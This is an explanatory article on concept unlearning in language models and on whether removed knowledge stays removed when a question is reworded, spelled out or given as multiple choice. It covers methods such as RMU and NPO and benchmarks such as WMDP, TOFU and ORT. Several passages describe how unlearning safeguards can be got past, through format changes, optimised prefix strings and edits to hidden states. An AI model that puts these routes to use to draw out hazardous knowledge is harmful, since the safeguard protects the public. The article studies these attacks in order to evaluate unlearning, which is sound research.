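# Does concept unlearning in language models hold across prompt formats?

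## What unlearning does and how one question can take many forms

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some part of what it learned no longer shows in its behaviour. The idea grew out of privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which let people ask a company to delete their data. A model trained on that data may still carry traces of it. Large language models widened the problem because they learn from text gathered across the web and can repeat private details, reproduce passages of copyrighted books, or answer questions that might help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without the unwanted text would solve the problem cleanly, but it costs too much to repeat for every request, so researchers look for cheaper ways to edit the finished model. In concept unlearning, the developer tries to remove the model's knowledge of a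 whole topic, person or idea, or at least to stop the model from using it.

An unlearning edit can look successful or unsuccessful depending on how the tester words the question. A model that gives no answer to a plain question may still pick the right option when the same question comes with four choices. This happens because of how language models produce answers and what the unlearning methods change.

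A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) write this probability as $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. The model produces a longer answer by repeating this step, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the training text more probable. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on a small, targeted dataset. Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning.

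They need two datasets. The forget set specifies what should go, and the retain set specifies what should stay. In a review of twelve methods, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give the general objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda$ for how much the developer prioritizes retention. The first term falls as the model forgets, and the second falls as it keeps its other abilities. The second term is necessary because, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization*, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has in a sense forgotten well but is useless.

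### Why developers want more than refusal

Developers already train models to decline harmful requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights, and people have found many prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusals. Removing dangerous text before training helps only to a degree, since a user who can fine-tune the model can put the information back. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a company should use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model just before deploying it. A successful jailbreak would then not expose that knowledge, because the model would no longer have it.

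Li and colleagues tried this on Yi-34B, an open 34-billion-parameter model. For one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt that the original model refused, an automated search for adversarial text broke the refusal in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning, 2,500 steps of the same search produced gibberish. Two prompts are weak evidence, and another of their experiments counts against the method. When they fine-tuned an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on cybersecurity questions recovered. That result is hard to interpret because the forget set itself teaches the missing material. But they also concede that their method, which changes only three layers of the network, may hide knowledge more than remove it.

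Removal has a drawback that refusal does not, because much scientific knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and a model without it can help neither. Li and colleagues suggest that companies keep the unedited model for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

### Three targets under one name

Researchers use "concept" to mean quite different things. The most common target of unlearning is a body of stored facts, such as the answers to a set of virology questions. The questions don't contain the answers, so the model has to retrieve them from its weights.

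A second target is a named entity. Ye and colleagues try to remove a model's knowledge of 200 well-known people, including the novelist Stephen King. This target overlaps with stored facts, since knowledge of a person consists largely of facts about them. But the name links these facts, so a method can target the model's internal representation of the name instead of each fact in turn.

The third target is an attribute that a reader can find in the input itself. Li and colleagues mention gender as a concept that earlier researchers had erased. Suppose a short biography reads "She trained as a surgeon in Leeds." The pronoun reveals the person's gender, and deleting stored facts won't change that. But a developer can change whether the model detects the attribute and uses it, for instance when guessing the person's profession. Linear concept erasure is one such method. It edits a model's internal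 vectors so that no linear classifier can read the attribute from them. A method that works for this kind of forgetting may not also remove a date of birth from the model's memory, or the reverse.

### The main methods and what they act on

The oldest approach simply runs training backwards. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to apply it to large language models. Gradient ascent minimises

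$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to output $y$ after prompt $x$. It acts on the probability of the particular token sequences in the forget set, pushing it down. The loss has no floor. Zhang and colleagues show that the push keeps roughly constant strength even on examples that the model has already forgotten, so the weights go on drifting until the output turns to nonsense, which they call catastrophic collapse. Yao and colleagues had met a related problem in a model of 1.3 billion parameters. After about 200 batches its loss on the harmful examples had climbed past 60, a very high value, yet it still produced harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches it answered the same prompts with blank space. A large change in the training loss is evidently a poor guide to what a model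 will do when someone asks it a question.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the same aim and adds a brake:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning. NPO also lowers the probability of the sequences in the forget set, but the 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss from falling below zero, and the pressure to lower an answer's probability weakens as the answer becomes much less probable than it originally was. $\beta$ controls how early this weakening begins. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

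Refusal tuning puts a new answer in place of the old one:

$$L_{IDK} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{idk} \mid x)\right]$$

with $y_{idk}$ a reply such as "I do not know the answer". It acts on what the model outputs after a given question, raising the probability of the refusal. The loss contains no term for the correct answer, which loses probability only because the refusal gains it.

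Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method first designed to fit models to human preferences, works on both replies at once. With the refusal as the preferred reply $y_w$ and the original answer as the rejected reply $y_l$, it minimises

$$L_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

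where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. DPO acts on the gap between the two replies. Deleting the preferred reply from this formula gives NPO, which is how Zhang and colleagues arrived at it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, does not touch output probabilities directly. It acts on the hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer of the network to the next:

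$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\|M_\theta(t) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\|M_\theta(t) - M_{0}(t)\right\|^2$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the hidden state at token $t$ in one chosen layer, $M_0(t)$ is that state in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are settings. The first term pushes the hidden states on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot process, while the second term keeps the hidden states on ordinary text near their original values.

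Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) starts from the observation that a language model can already imitate someone ignorant. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, put two different contexts in front of a passage, one that presents the writer as an expert in the topic ($c_-$) and one that presents the writer as a novice ($c_+$). They then build a target distribution:

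$$P_{erased}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P_\theta(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P_\theta(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

The formula raises the probability of tokens that a novice would be more likely to write and lowers that of tokens typical of the expert, and $\eta$ sets the strength. All the probabilities on the right-hand side come from the original model. The new model learns to match this target through small matrices added to its early layers, so ELM acts on next-token probabilities throughout a passage. Separate terms preserve behaviour on unrelated text and, in smaller models, fluency. Fan and colleagues place ELM among the methods that teach refusal, though its target is fluent text without the expertise and the formula includes no set refusal phrase.

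The methods also differ in the format of their training text, and different studies can use different text for the same method. TOFU, in the table, is a set of questions about invented authors.

| Method | Text used for forgetting |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Prompts with unwanted outputs (Yao and colleagues); question–answer pairs (TOFU); unstructured prose (Ye and colleagues) |
| NPO | Question–answer pairs from TOFU (Zhang and colleagues); unstructured prose (Ye and colleagues) |
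| Refusal tuning | Questions, each with a refusal as the answer |
| DPO | Questions, each with a refusal and the original answer |
| RMU | Biology papers from PubMed and passages from GitHub |
| ELM | Passages of up to 700 characters, with an expert or novice context in front, plus some text-completion examples |

A statement that "NPO generalises to fill-in-the-blank questions" therefore means little until one knows whether the model trained on prose or on questions.

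### WMDP and TOFU

Two test sets recur throughout this research. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions leave out the most dangerous knowledge and cover its precursors, components and closely related topics, on the theory that a model that lacks this knowledge will also lack the most dangerous kind. To test this theory, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

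The prompt consists of a line naming the subject, the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:", with no solved examples. The evaluator compares the model's scores for the tokens A, B, C and D and counts the highest as its answer, so the model never has to write a sentence. Guessing would give 25%. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. The model's overall score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only one point, but its accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

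RMU trained on papers and code, but these figures come from a multiple-choice test, so some forgetting carries over from one format to another. The scores don't show how far it extends beyond this template.

The Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU) takes a more controlled approach. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question–answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs, then used unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Fan and colleagues, however, find no consensus on the best benchmark and prefer WMDP, which needs no preliminary fine-tuning.

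Maini and colleagues score answers in three ways. One is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length. Another, ROUGE-L recall, measures how much of the reference answer reappears in the model's own. The third compares wrong answers with right ones:

$$R_{truth} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The five $\hat a_i$ are false answers to question $q$, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the true answer, and the exponents correct for length in tokens. A low ratio means that the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false ones, even if it no longer produces the original sentence.

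Because the authors are fictitious, the model learned everything it knows about them in one short round of fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore fine-tune the base model on the retain set alone to see how a model behaves when it has never been trained on the forgotten authors. Maini and colleagues compare the truth ratios of this reference model and the unlearned one with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They call the resulting p-value forget quality. A high value means that the test found no significant difference between the two models, which is weaker than showing that they are alike. Even so, with 1% of the data to forget, none of the four methods they tried reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

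No such reference exists for WMDP. The models learned hazardous biology during pretraining, from passages scattered among trillions of tokens that outsiders usually cannot inspect. A fair comparison would require finding and removing every relevant passage, then retraining the whole model. Researchers instead compare scores with chance, 25%, which is an imperfect substitute. A model that had never read the hazardous papers might still beat 25% by using ordinary biology to rule out implausible options, so a score slightly above chance does not prove that dangerous knowledge remains. A model that scores at chance may still have the knowledge and have lost only the ability to choose the right letter.

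### One question in five forms

Ye and colleagues use Stephen King's year of birth to show how a question about a single fact can take many forms. The table below shows five forms of the question. The answer is always 1947, but the tokens the model has to produce are not always the same.

| Form | Prompt | Output required |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | When was Stephen King born? | 1947 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Stephen King was born in the year ___. | 1947 |
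| Multiple choice | In which year was Stephen King born? A. 1939 B. 1947 C. 1952 D. 1961 | B |
| Letter by letter | When was Stephen King born? Give the answer one character at a time. | 1, 9, 4, 7 |
| Few-shot | When was Jane Austen born? 1775. When was Agatha Christie born? 1890. When was Stephen King born? | 1947 |

The first two forms call for the same output after different text. If a model has learned to refuse questions about King, the unfinished sentence may lack the cue that triggers the refusal. The few-shot prompt also calls for "1947", but it starts with two solved examples that set a pattern of replying with a year, which could make the model less likely to refuse.

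Multiple choice changes what the model has to output. The year is already in the prompt, so the model only has to recognise it and produce the letter B. Gradient ascent on prose about King lowers the probability of "1947" in sentences about him, but it does not target the probability of "B". Asking for the answer to be spelled out has a similar effect, because a language model treats a whole word and its separate characters as unrelated tokens. King's profession shows this more clearly than the year, which some models already split into digits. The single token "author" has little in common with the tokens for its six letters. Ye and colleagues use the term form-dependent bias for forgetting that holds in the trained form and weakens in others.

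These objectives explain why this can happen. In each, the forget term averages over the text in the forget set, and no term covers other ways of asking the same question. If a model trained on open questions also fails the multiple-choice version, the forgetting has generalised. Developers may hope for this, but they have not directly trained it. In 2023, Yao and colleagues listed generalisation to unseen prompts among their goals. A year later, Maini and colleagues warned that a method might change the output only around a particular query and so give a false promise of unlearning. TOFU's truth ratio does not test whether forgetting carries over to other forms of a question, because it rewords only the answer.

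## How robustness across prompt formats is measured

Evaluators test whether forgetting carries over from one question format to another by asking a model for the same facts in several formats and comparing the scores. Some formats are harder than others even for the original model, and some are easier to pass by guessing, so a gap between two scores doesn't always mean that the model has lost a fact in one format and kept it in the other.

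### What a fair comparison needs

Every format should cover the same facts. If the multiple-choice questions are about Stephen King's novels and the open questions are about his childhood, the scores may differ only because the model had learned more about the novels. ORT, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, covers each person in all the formats shown earlier for Stephen King except the few-shot prompt. It also has retain-set tasks in these formats, for eight tasks in all.

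The evaluator also needs the original model's score in each format, because an accuracy of 30% after unlearning is a large drop from 70% but hardly any drop from 33%.

Scores on the retain set show whether errors in a format have causes other than forgetting. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) breaks down errors by format for models made to forget individual scientific claims. Unlearning damaged answers about the claims to be kept most in fill-in-the-blank questions and least in multiple choice, so some of the fill-in-the-blank errors on forgotten claims are probably general damage. On the forget set, the models made more errors in true/false and assertion–reason questions than in the other two formats. The paper interprets this as stronger forgetting, but raw error rates are weak support for that interpretation. Guessing gives wrong answers to half of true/false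 questions but three quarters of four-option questions, so the same error rate means different things in the two formats. Assertion–reason questions also require the model to judge whether one statement explains another, and the models often failed at that step.

Small changes to a template can also cause problems. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) puts the same multiple-choice questions into six templates and uses the standard deviation of the results to measure robustness. One variant changes only the line breaks. Another tells the model to choose a fifth option, "I don't know", if it isn't confident. That instruction could lower accuracy, even below 25%, without changing what the model knows, because a model that always picks the fifth option gets nothing right. The test uses only forget-set questions, so it doesn't measure how much the same templates would change scores on knowledge the model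 was supposed to keep.

Finally, the evaluator needs a floor, the score of a model that lacks the knowledge. Evaluators usually use chance level, but it can be too low. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small open model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on the rest. They expected no improvement because they took the training and test questions to concern different people, but accuracy rose significantly. The model had evidently learned regularities in the questions that helped it choose the right option. Solved examples in a few-shot prompt might teach a model some of the same regularities, so a retrained reference should get the same examples as the unlearned model.

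A prompt can itself supply the answers. Some evaluators run an automated search for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when the string is placed before each question. Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. Encoding the right option for 55% of WMDP's biology questions takes only about 1,430. They overtrained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the biology questions, searched for a string using that model and seven of the questions, and then gave the string to the ordinary version of the model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had not undergone unlearning. The string may have carried answers, as Feng and colleagues suspect, or it may have made the model better at multiple choice in general. Either way, a similar rise in an unlearned model would not prove that the knowledge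 had survived. An ordinary paraphrase carries far less information than an optimised string, but running each prompt on the original model as well is an easy precaution.

### Summarising several scores

The table shows an invented example. Four versions of a four-option test cover the same facts, and guessing would give 25% in each.

| Format (invented data) | Original | Unlearned | Relative drop | Share retained, r |
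|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiple choice | 70% | 27% | 61% | 4% |
| Paraphrased | 68% | 30% | 56% | 12% |
| Translated | 62% | 45% | 27% | 54% |
| With solved examples | 66% | 52% | 21% | 66% |
| Average | 66.5% | 38.5% | 41% | 34% |

Average accuracy falls from 66.5% to 38.5%, but worst-case accuracy, the score in the format where the unlearned model does best, is 52%. A developer who wants to know what a typical user will see might care about the average, if the four formats are about as common in real use as in the test. Someone trying to get hazardous information out of the model will use whichever format works, so for WMDP the worst case matters more.

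Spread measures how much the scores differ across formats. Here the gap between the highest and lowest score grows from 8 points to 25, and the standard deviation grows from about 3 to about 10. But spread is only useful alongside a measure of how much the model has forgotten, because a model that scores 70% in every format and one that scores 25% in every format both have a spread of zero.

The relative drop divides the loss of accuracy by the original accuracy. It has no fixed maximum for a model that ends up guessing. Falling to 25% is a drop of 64% in the plain format but only 60% in the translated one, because the original model started from a lower score there. Subtracting chance first solves this:

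$$r = \frac{a_{unlearned} - c}{a_{original} - c}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy in one format and $c$ is the chance level. In the plain format, $r$ is (27 − 25)/(70 − 25), or about 4%. With solved examples it is (52 − 25)/(66 − 25), or about 66%. The average of the four values is 34%, so reporting only the average would hide that the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance score with solved examples.

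A model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest will score $k + (1-k)/4$. Under this assumption, an original score of 66% corresponds to knowing about 55% of the answers, a score of 52% after unlearning corresponds to knowing 36%, and $r$ is the ratio of these two shares. Real models also have partial knowledge that lets them rule out one or two options, so $r$ only approximates this ratio.

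The correction changes how one reads published results. In Li and colleagues' figures for RMU on Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell by 51% of its original value in biology and by 36% in cybersecurity, but $r$ is nearly the same, at about 16% in biology and 17% in cybersecurity. The uncorrected drops suggest that the model forgot much more biology because the original model was weaker in cybersecurity and had less accuracy to lose there.

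When the original model scores close to chance, $r$ becomes unreliable. If the original model scored 30% in some format, a change of one percentage point in the unlearned model's score would shift $r$ by 20 points. An evaluator should leave such a format out or report $r$ with its margin of error. If a retrained reference exists, its score in the same format should replace $c$.

### Guessing and the choice of the worst format

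Worst-case accuracy uses one format for the whole test. A stricter rule checks every format for each question and counts the fact as leaked if any of them yields the right answer. With multiple choice this rule produces absurd results. A model that guesses has a 75% chance of being wrong each time, so over five independent attempts it will be right at least once on

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$$

of the questions. With ten attempts the figure is 94%. An evaluator who forgot about guessing would conclude that a completely ignorant model had leaked most of what it was supposed to forget. The same problem arises for leak@k, which looks for a leak among several sampled replies to one prompt, if the replies are option letters.

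The rule makes more sense for free-text answers, where a lucky guess is much less likely. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of the question. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, its test combined nine paraphrases with prompts that also contained retain-set questions. Compared with a single query, this raised measured accuracy on the forget set by 6–28%, depending on the unlearning method. It also raised accuracy by 17% for the base model, which had not undergone unlearning, so some of the increase in the unlearned models must come from having more chances to answer. A 6% rise is smaller than the base model's and is not by itself evidence that forgetting depends on the wording. Evaluators who use this rule should also apply it to the original model and, if there is one, a retrained reference model.

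Reporting the highest score among many formats has a similar effect, though a far milder one. Accuracy on a finite test varies by chance, and the highest of several scores is more likely than the others to have had good luck. For a model that guesses on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1273}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If a model's true accuracy is 25% in all ten formats, the highest of ten independent scores will average about 1.5 standard errors above that, so the reported worst case would be just under 27%. On the 408 chemistry questions, where the standard error is 2.1 points, it would be about 28%. The effect is smaller if the model tends to give the same answers in different formats. An evaluator can remove the bias by choosing the worst format on half the questions and reporting accuracy on the other half.

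If the invented test above had 1,273 questions, luck could not explain the score of 52%. But the 27% in the plain format would be less than two standard errors above chance, and the corresponding $r$ of 4% could easily be zero.

### Letters, full answers and free text

Evaluators have several ways of deciding whether a model has answered correctly. The usual method for WMDP is letter scoring, which takes the highest-scoring option letter as the model's answer. Because language models are sensitive to the wording of prompts, Li and colleagues used a widely shared software package to give every model the same prompt template, which makes models easier to compare.

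Letter scoring always produces an answer, even for a model that would never have written any of the four letters. Fan and colleagues show this in their study of twelve unlearning methods, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and WMDP's biology material. NPO and RMU looked almost equally good by letter scoring, with accuracies of 28% and 27%. On one question, the original model chose the correct option, B, while both unlearned models chose D. When the models wrote their own answers instead, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced a sentence fragment unrelated to the options.

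RMU kept the raw scores for the four answer letters roughly in their original range but changed their order. NPO pushed all four scores close to zero, leaving them almost equal, while several meaningless tokens scored much higher. An accuracy near 25% can therefore come from a model that scores the wrong letters highest or from one that is no longer likely to output any of the letters.

Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice accuracy is too narrow a test of both what a model has forgotten and what it has kept. The model scored 46% on MMLU after NPO, compared with 60% after RMU, but the two methods scored about the same when averaged over three multiple-choice tests of general ability. The NPO model did much worse on tests that require writing, in which models had to follow instructions and solve maths problems. Li and colleagues' results show an even clearer case. After SCRUB, an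 older unlearning method, Zephyr-7B still scored 51.2% on MMLU, down from 58.1%, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43, near the bottom of the scale.

This evidence shows that multiple-choice tests can miss serious damage to a model, but not whether they also miss surviving knowledge. Fan and colleagues' alternative measure, which they call open question answering, addresses this only in part. A second model judges whether each reply entails the correct answer, and the score is the share of replies that do. But the questions still list the four options, and the prompt begins with two solved examples in the style of "C. tiger" to keep the model's replies within those options. The test therefore measures whether a model can write out an option it has been shown. If the multiple-choice test used WMDP's usual template without examples, the two tests also differ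 in both the form of the output and the number of solved examples, so either could explain a difference in scores.

The choice of measure did affect the results for methods that teach refusal. They forgot much less than the other methods under letter scoring, but their results varied widely under entailment, where DPO did best among them. One likely reason is that learning to refuse may leave a model's ranking of the four letters intact.

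Generated answers also depend less on where the correct option appears, so *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) puts the options in the question but grades the text that the model writes. The evaluator then has to decide how to treat replies that name no option. If nonsense counts as a wrong answer, a broken model gets a perfect score for forgetting. It is better to report the share of unusable replies separately and to check whether the model also writes nonsense on the retain set.

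Full-answer scoring avoids both letters and generation. O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, leave the options out of the prompt and run the model once for each of them. For an option $a$ that is $|a|$ tokens long, they compute

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the question, and the option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. Dividing by length keeps long options from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The model can't compare the options with one another, which removes many opportunities for clever guessing. On the other hand, the score depends on the wording of each option. A model may know that King was born in 1947 and still assign a low probability to "the second year after the war ended". Some questions don't work at all in this form, such as those with the option "all of the above".

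Whether a test scores the answer letter or the full answer text can reverse the conclusion about whether unlearned knowledge has come back. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, placing an optimised string before the questions brought an unlearned model almost back to its original accuracy when they scored letters. The same kind of attack gained little when they scored the text of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues altered a model's hidden states to make it answer correctly, which raised multiple-choice scores but not full-answer scores. They suspect that the attack had taught the model general tricks for multiple choice.

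Free-text questions are closest to how people use a chatbot, but someone has to grade the answers. Automatic measures of word overlap such as ROUGE can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses different words, and *Unlearning That Lasts* replaces ROUGE with a language model as judge for its RWKU results. But a lenient judge might accept "sometime in the 1940s" as King's year of birth, which a model could guess from the dates of his novels. Small errors add up when the evaluator tries each question several times and counts any success as a leak. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of the replies from a model that doesn't know the answers, ten independent attempts per question will produce a false leak on about 18% of the questions. Grading a retrained reference's replies with the same judge would reveal the error rate. Without such a reference, the evaluator can have people check a sample of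 the accepted answers.

### Versions of WMDP that resist shortcuts

A model can do better than chance on WMDP's biology questions without the relevant knowledge, contrary to what all of these scoring methods assume. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When they showed three large open models only the options, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

All three models picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions and called the remaining 868 Robust MCQA (multiple-choice question answering). For full-answer scoring, they removed from the original 1,273 the 197 questions that make no sense without the options, and called the remaining 1,076 Verified Cloze. "Cloze" means fill-in-the-blank, but each item is still a question followed by "Answer:",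 and the model only rates the four possible answers.

Sometimes only one option is a true statement about biology, so a model can use its knowledge of biology to choose correctly without seeing the question. Robust MCQA may therefore leave out some questions that test real knowledge, along with those that a model can answer from the length or style of the options.

The same study provides an approximate retrained reference, which WMDP had lacked. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents containing two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats. The table compares a model trained on all the text with one trained on the most strictly filtered text. The last column shows $r$ calculated as if the filtered model were an unlearned one, with 25% as the floor.

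| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology questions (1,273) | 52.8% | 39.9% | 54% |
| Questions with shortcuts (405) | 73.3% | 49.1% | 50% |
| Robust MCQA (868) | 43.2% | 34.7% | 53% |
| Verified Cloze (1,076) | 36.3% | 24.4% | about 0 |

On the full set, a model that had read almost none of the hazardous material would appear to have retained more than half of its knowledge. The realistic floor for a model like this is closer to 40% than to 25%. Removing the shortcut questions lowers both scores but leaves $r$ almost unchanged, so 25% isn't a good floor on Robust MCQA either. The filtered model may still use ordinary biology to rule out options, or the filter may have missed some relevant documents. Its score on Verified Cloze is no better than chance, which suggests that little of the specific knowledge remains.

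Unfamiliarity with multiple choice probably doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and one trained with a milder filter extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on Robust MCQA, so the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

These results also suggest that a very low score may mean unlearning did more than remove the targeted knowledge. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the biology questions, well below the 39.9% of a model that had hardly seen the material. The two models differ in size and training, so the comparison is rough, but Zephyr also fell to chance on MMLU's virology questions. RMU probably removed some ordinary biology or weakened the model's ability to answer questions on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like RMU,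 disrupts a model's hidden states on harmful text. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on Robust MCQA, but filtering gave lower scores on Verified Cloze.

Verified Cloze has the most believable floor of the four tests but is the least precise. The unfiltered model scores only 36.3%, which leaves about 11 points between full knowledge and none. For an unlearned model near chance, the standard error of $r$ is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 4 on the full multiple-choice set. A developer who measured an $r$ of zero on Verified Cloze could not rule out that the model had kept a fifth of what it knew.

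## The same fact asked in different question forms

The ORT benchmark by Ye and colleagues can be used to compare question forms directly. In each run, a model unlearns one of the benchmark's 200 people, and the main results are averages over the runs for the first 100.

The benchmark starts from open questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the open questions to ask for the answer letter by letter and turned the fill-in-the-blank sentences into multiple-choice questions. Each original and its rewrite therefore test the same fact. Comparisons across the two pairs of formats are less exact because the forget set has 2,879 open questions and 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, so their facts can't match one to one.

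For each question, Ye and colleagues computed the probability that the model gave the correct answer. This measure detects partial forgetting that a right-or-wrong score would miss, but very different outcomes can produce the same average. For example, the average can fall by half because every correct answer becomes half as probable, or because the probability of half the correct answers drops to zero and the rest don't change.

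The study tested four methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Gradient ascent and NPO used prose about the person as training data, while refusal tuning and DPO used questions with answers. The table shows the results for Llama3. The first row is the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning, and the other rows show the drop as a share of that value.

| Llama3, forget set | Open question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
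|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Drop after gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| Drop after NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Drop after refusal tuning | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Drop after DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

No method came close to removing the answers in any question form. Even the largest drop, for refusal tuning on open questions, left the correct answer with an average probability of 19%. Ye and colleagues found that models unlearned with these methods often still answered questions about Stephen King correctly.

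### Forgetting that depends on the question format

Refusal tuning worked best on open questions, the format it trained on, and barely worked on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues call this cross-task transfer failure. One can see how it might arise by splitting the probability of an answer into two factors:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

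Refusal tuning acts mainly on the first factor. If the model came to refuse 58% of open questions about King and changed in no other way, the probability of the correct answers would drop by 58% even though the model had forgotten nothing. An unfinished sentence may not trigger the refusal, and a multiple-choice prompt requires a letter at a point where the training data contained no refusals. The first factor then stays close to its old value, and the model can still give the answers it knows.

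Llama3's scores on general tests fit this account. Refusal tuning and DPO hardly changed its scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which are multiple-choice, but clearly lowered its score on TriviaQA, which asks for free-text answers. These tests are not about the forgotten people, so the models had learned to refuse a type of question as well as a topic.

On Mistral, refusal tuning followed the same order, with drops of 33% on open questions, 24% on fill-in-the-blank and 11% on multiple choice. DPO instead lowered the probability of the answers about as much on fill-in-the-blank (38%) as on open questions (36%), so training on questions can sometimes carry over to unfinished sentences. Its drop on multiple choice was still only 11%.

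### Forgetting that depends on the answer's tokens

Gradient ascent and NPO train on prose, so their unlearning isn't tied to a particular question format. They lowered the answers' probability by similar amounts in open questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. They work less well when the model has to express the same answer in different tokens, a problem Ye and colleagues call unseen token generalization failure.

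Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Stephen King is an American author". Gradient ascent changes the weights to make "author" less probable at that point. It could do this by weakening the model's internal association between King and writing, or by leaving that association intact and weakening only the last step, in which the model turns it into the token "author". Either change would satisfy the training objective, but only the first would also stop the model from spelling out a-u-t-h-o-r. On Llama3, gradient ascent reduced the probability of the answers by 42% when the model gave them normally and by 15% when it spelled out the same answers, so much of the forgetting seems to have affected only the last step.

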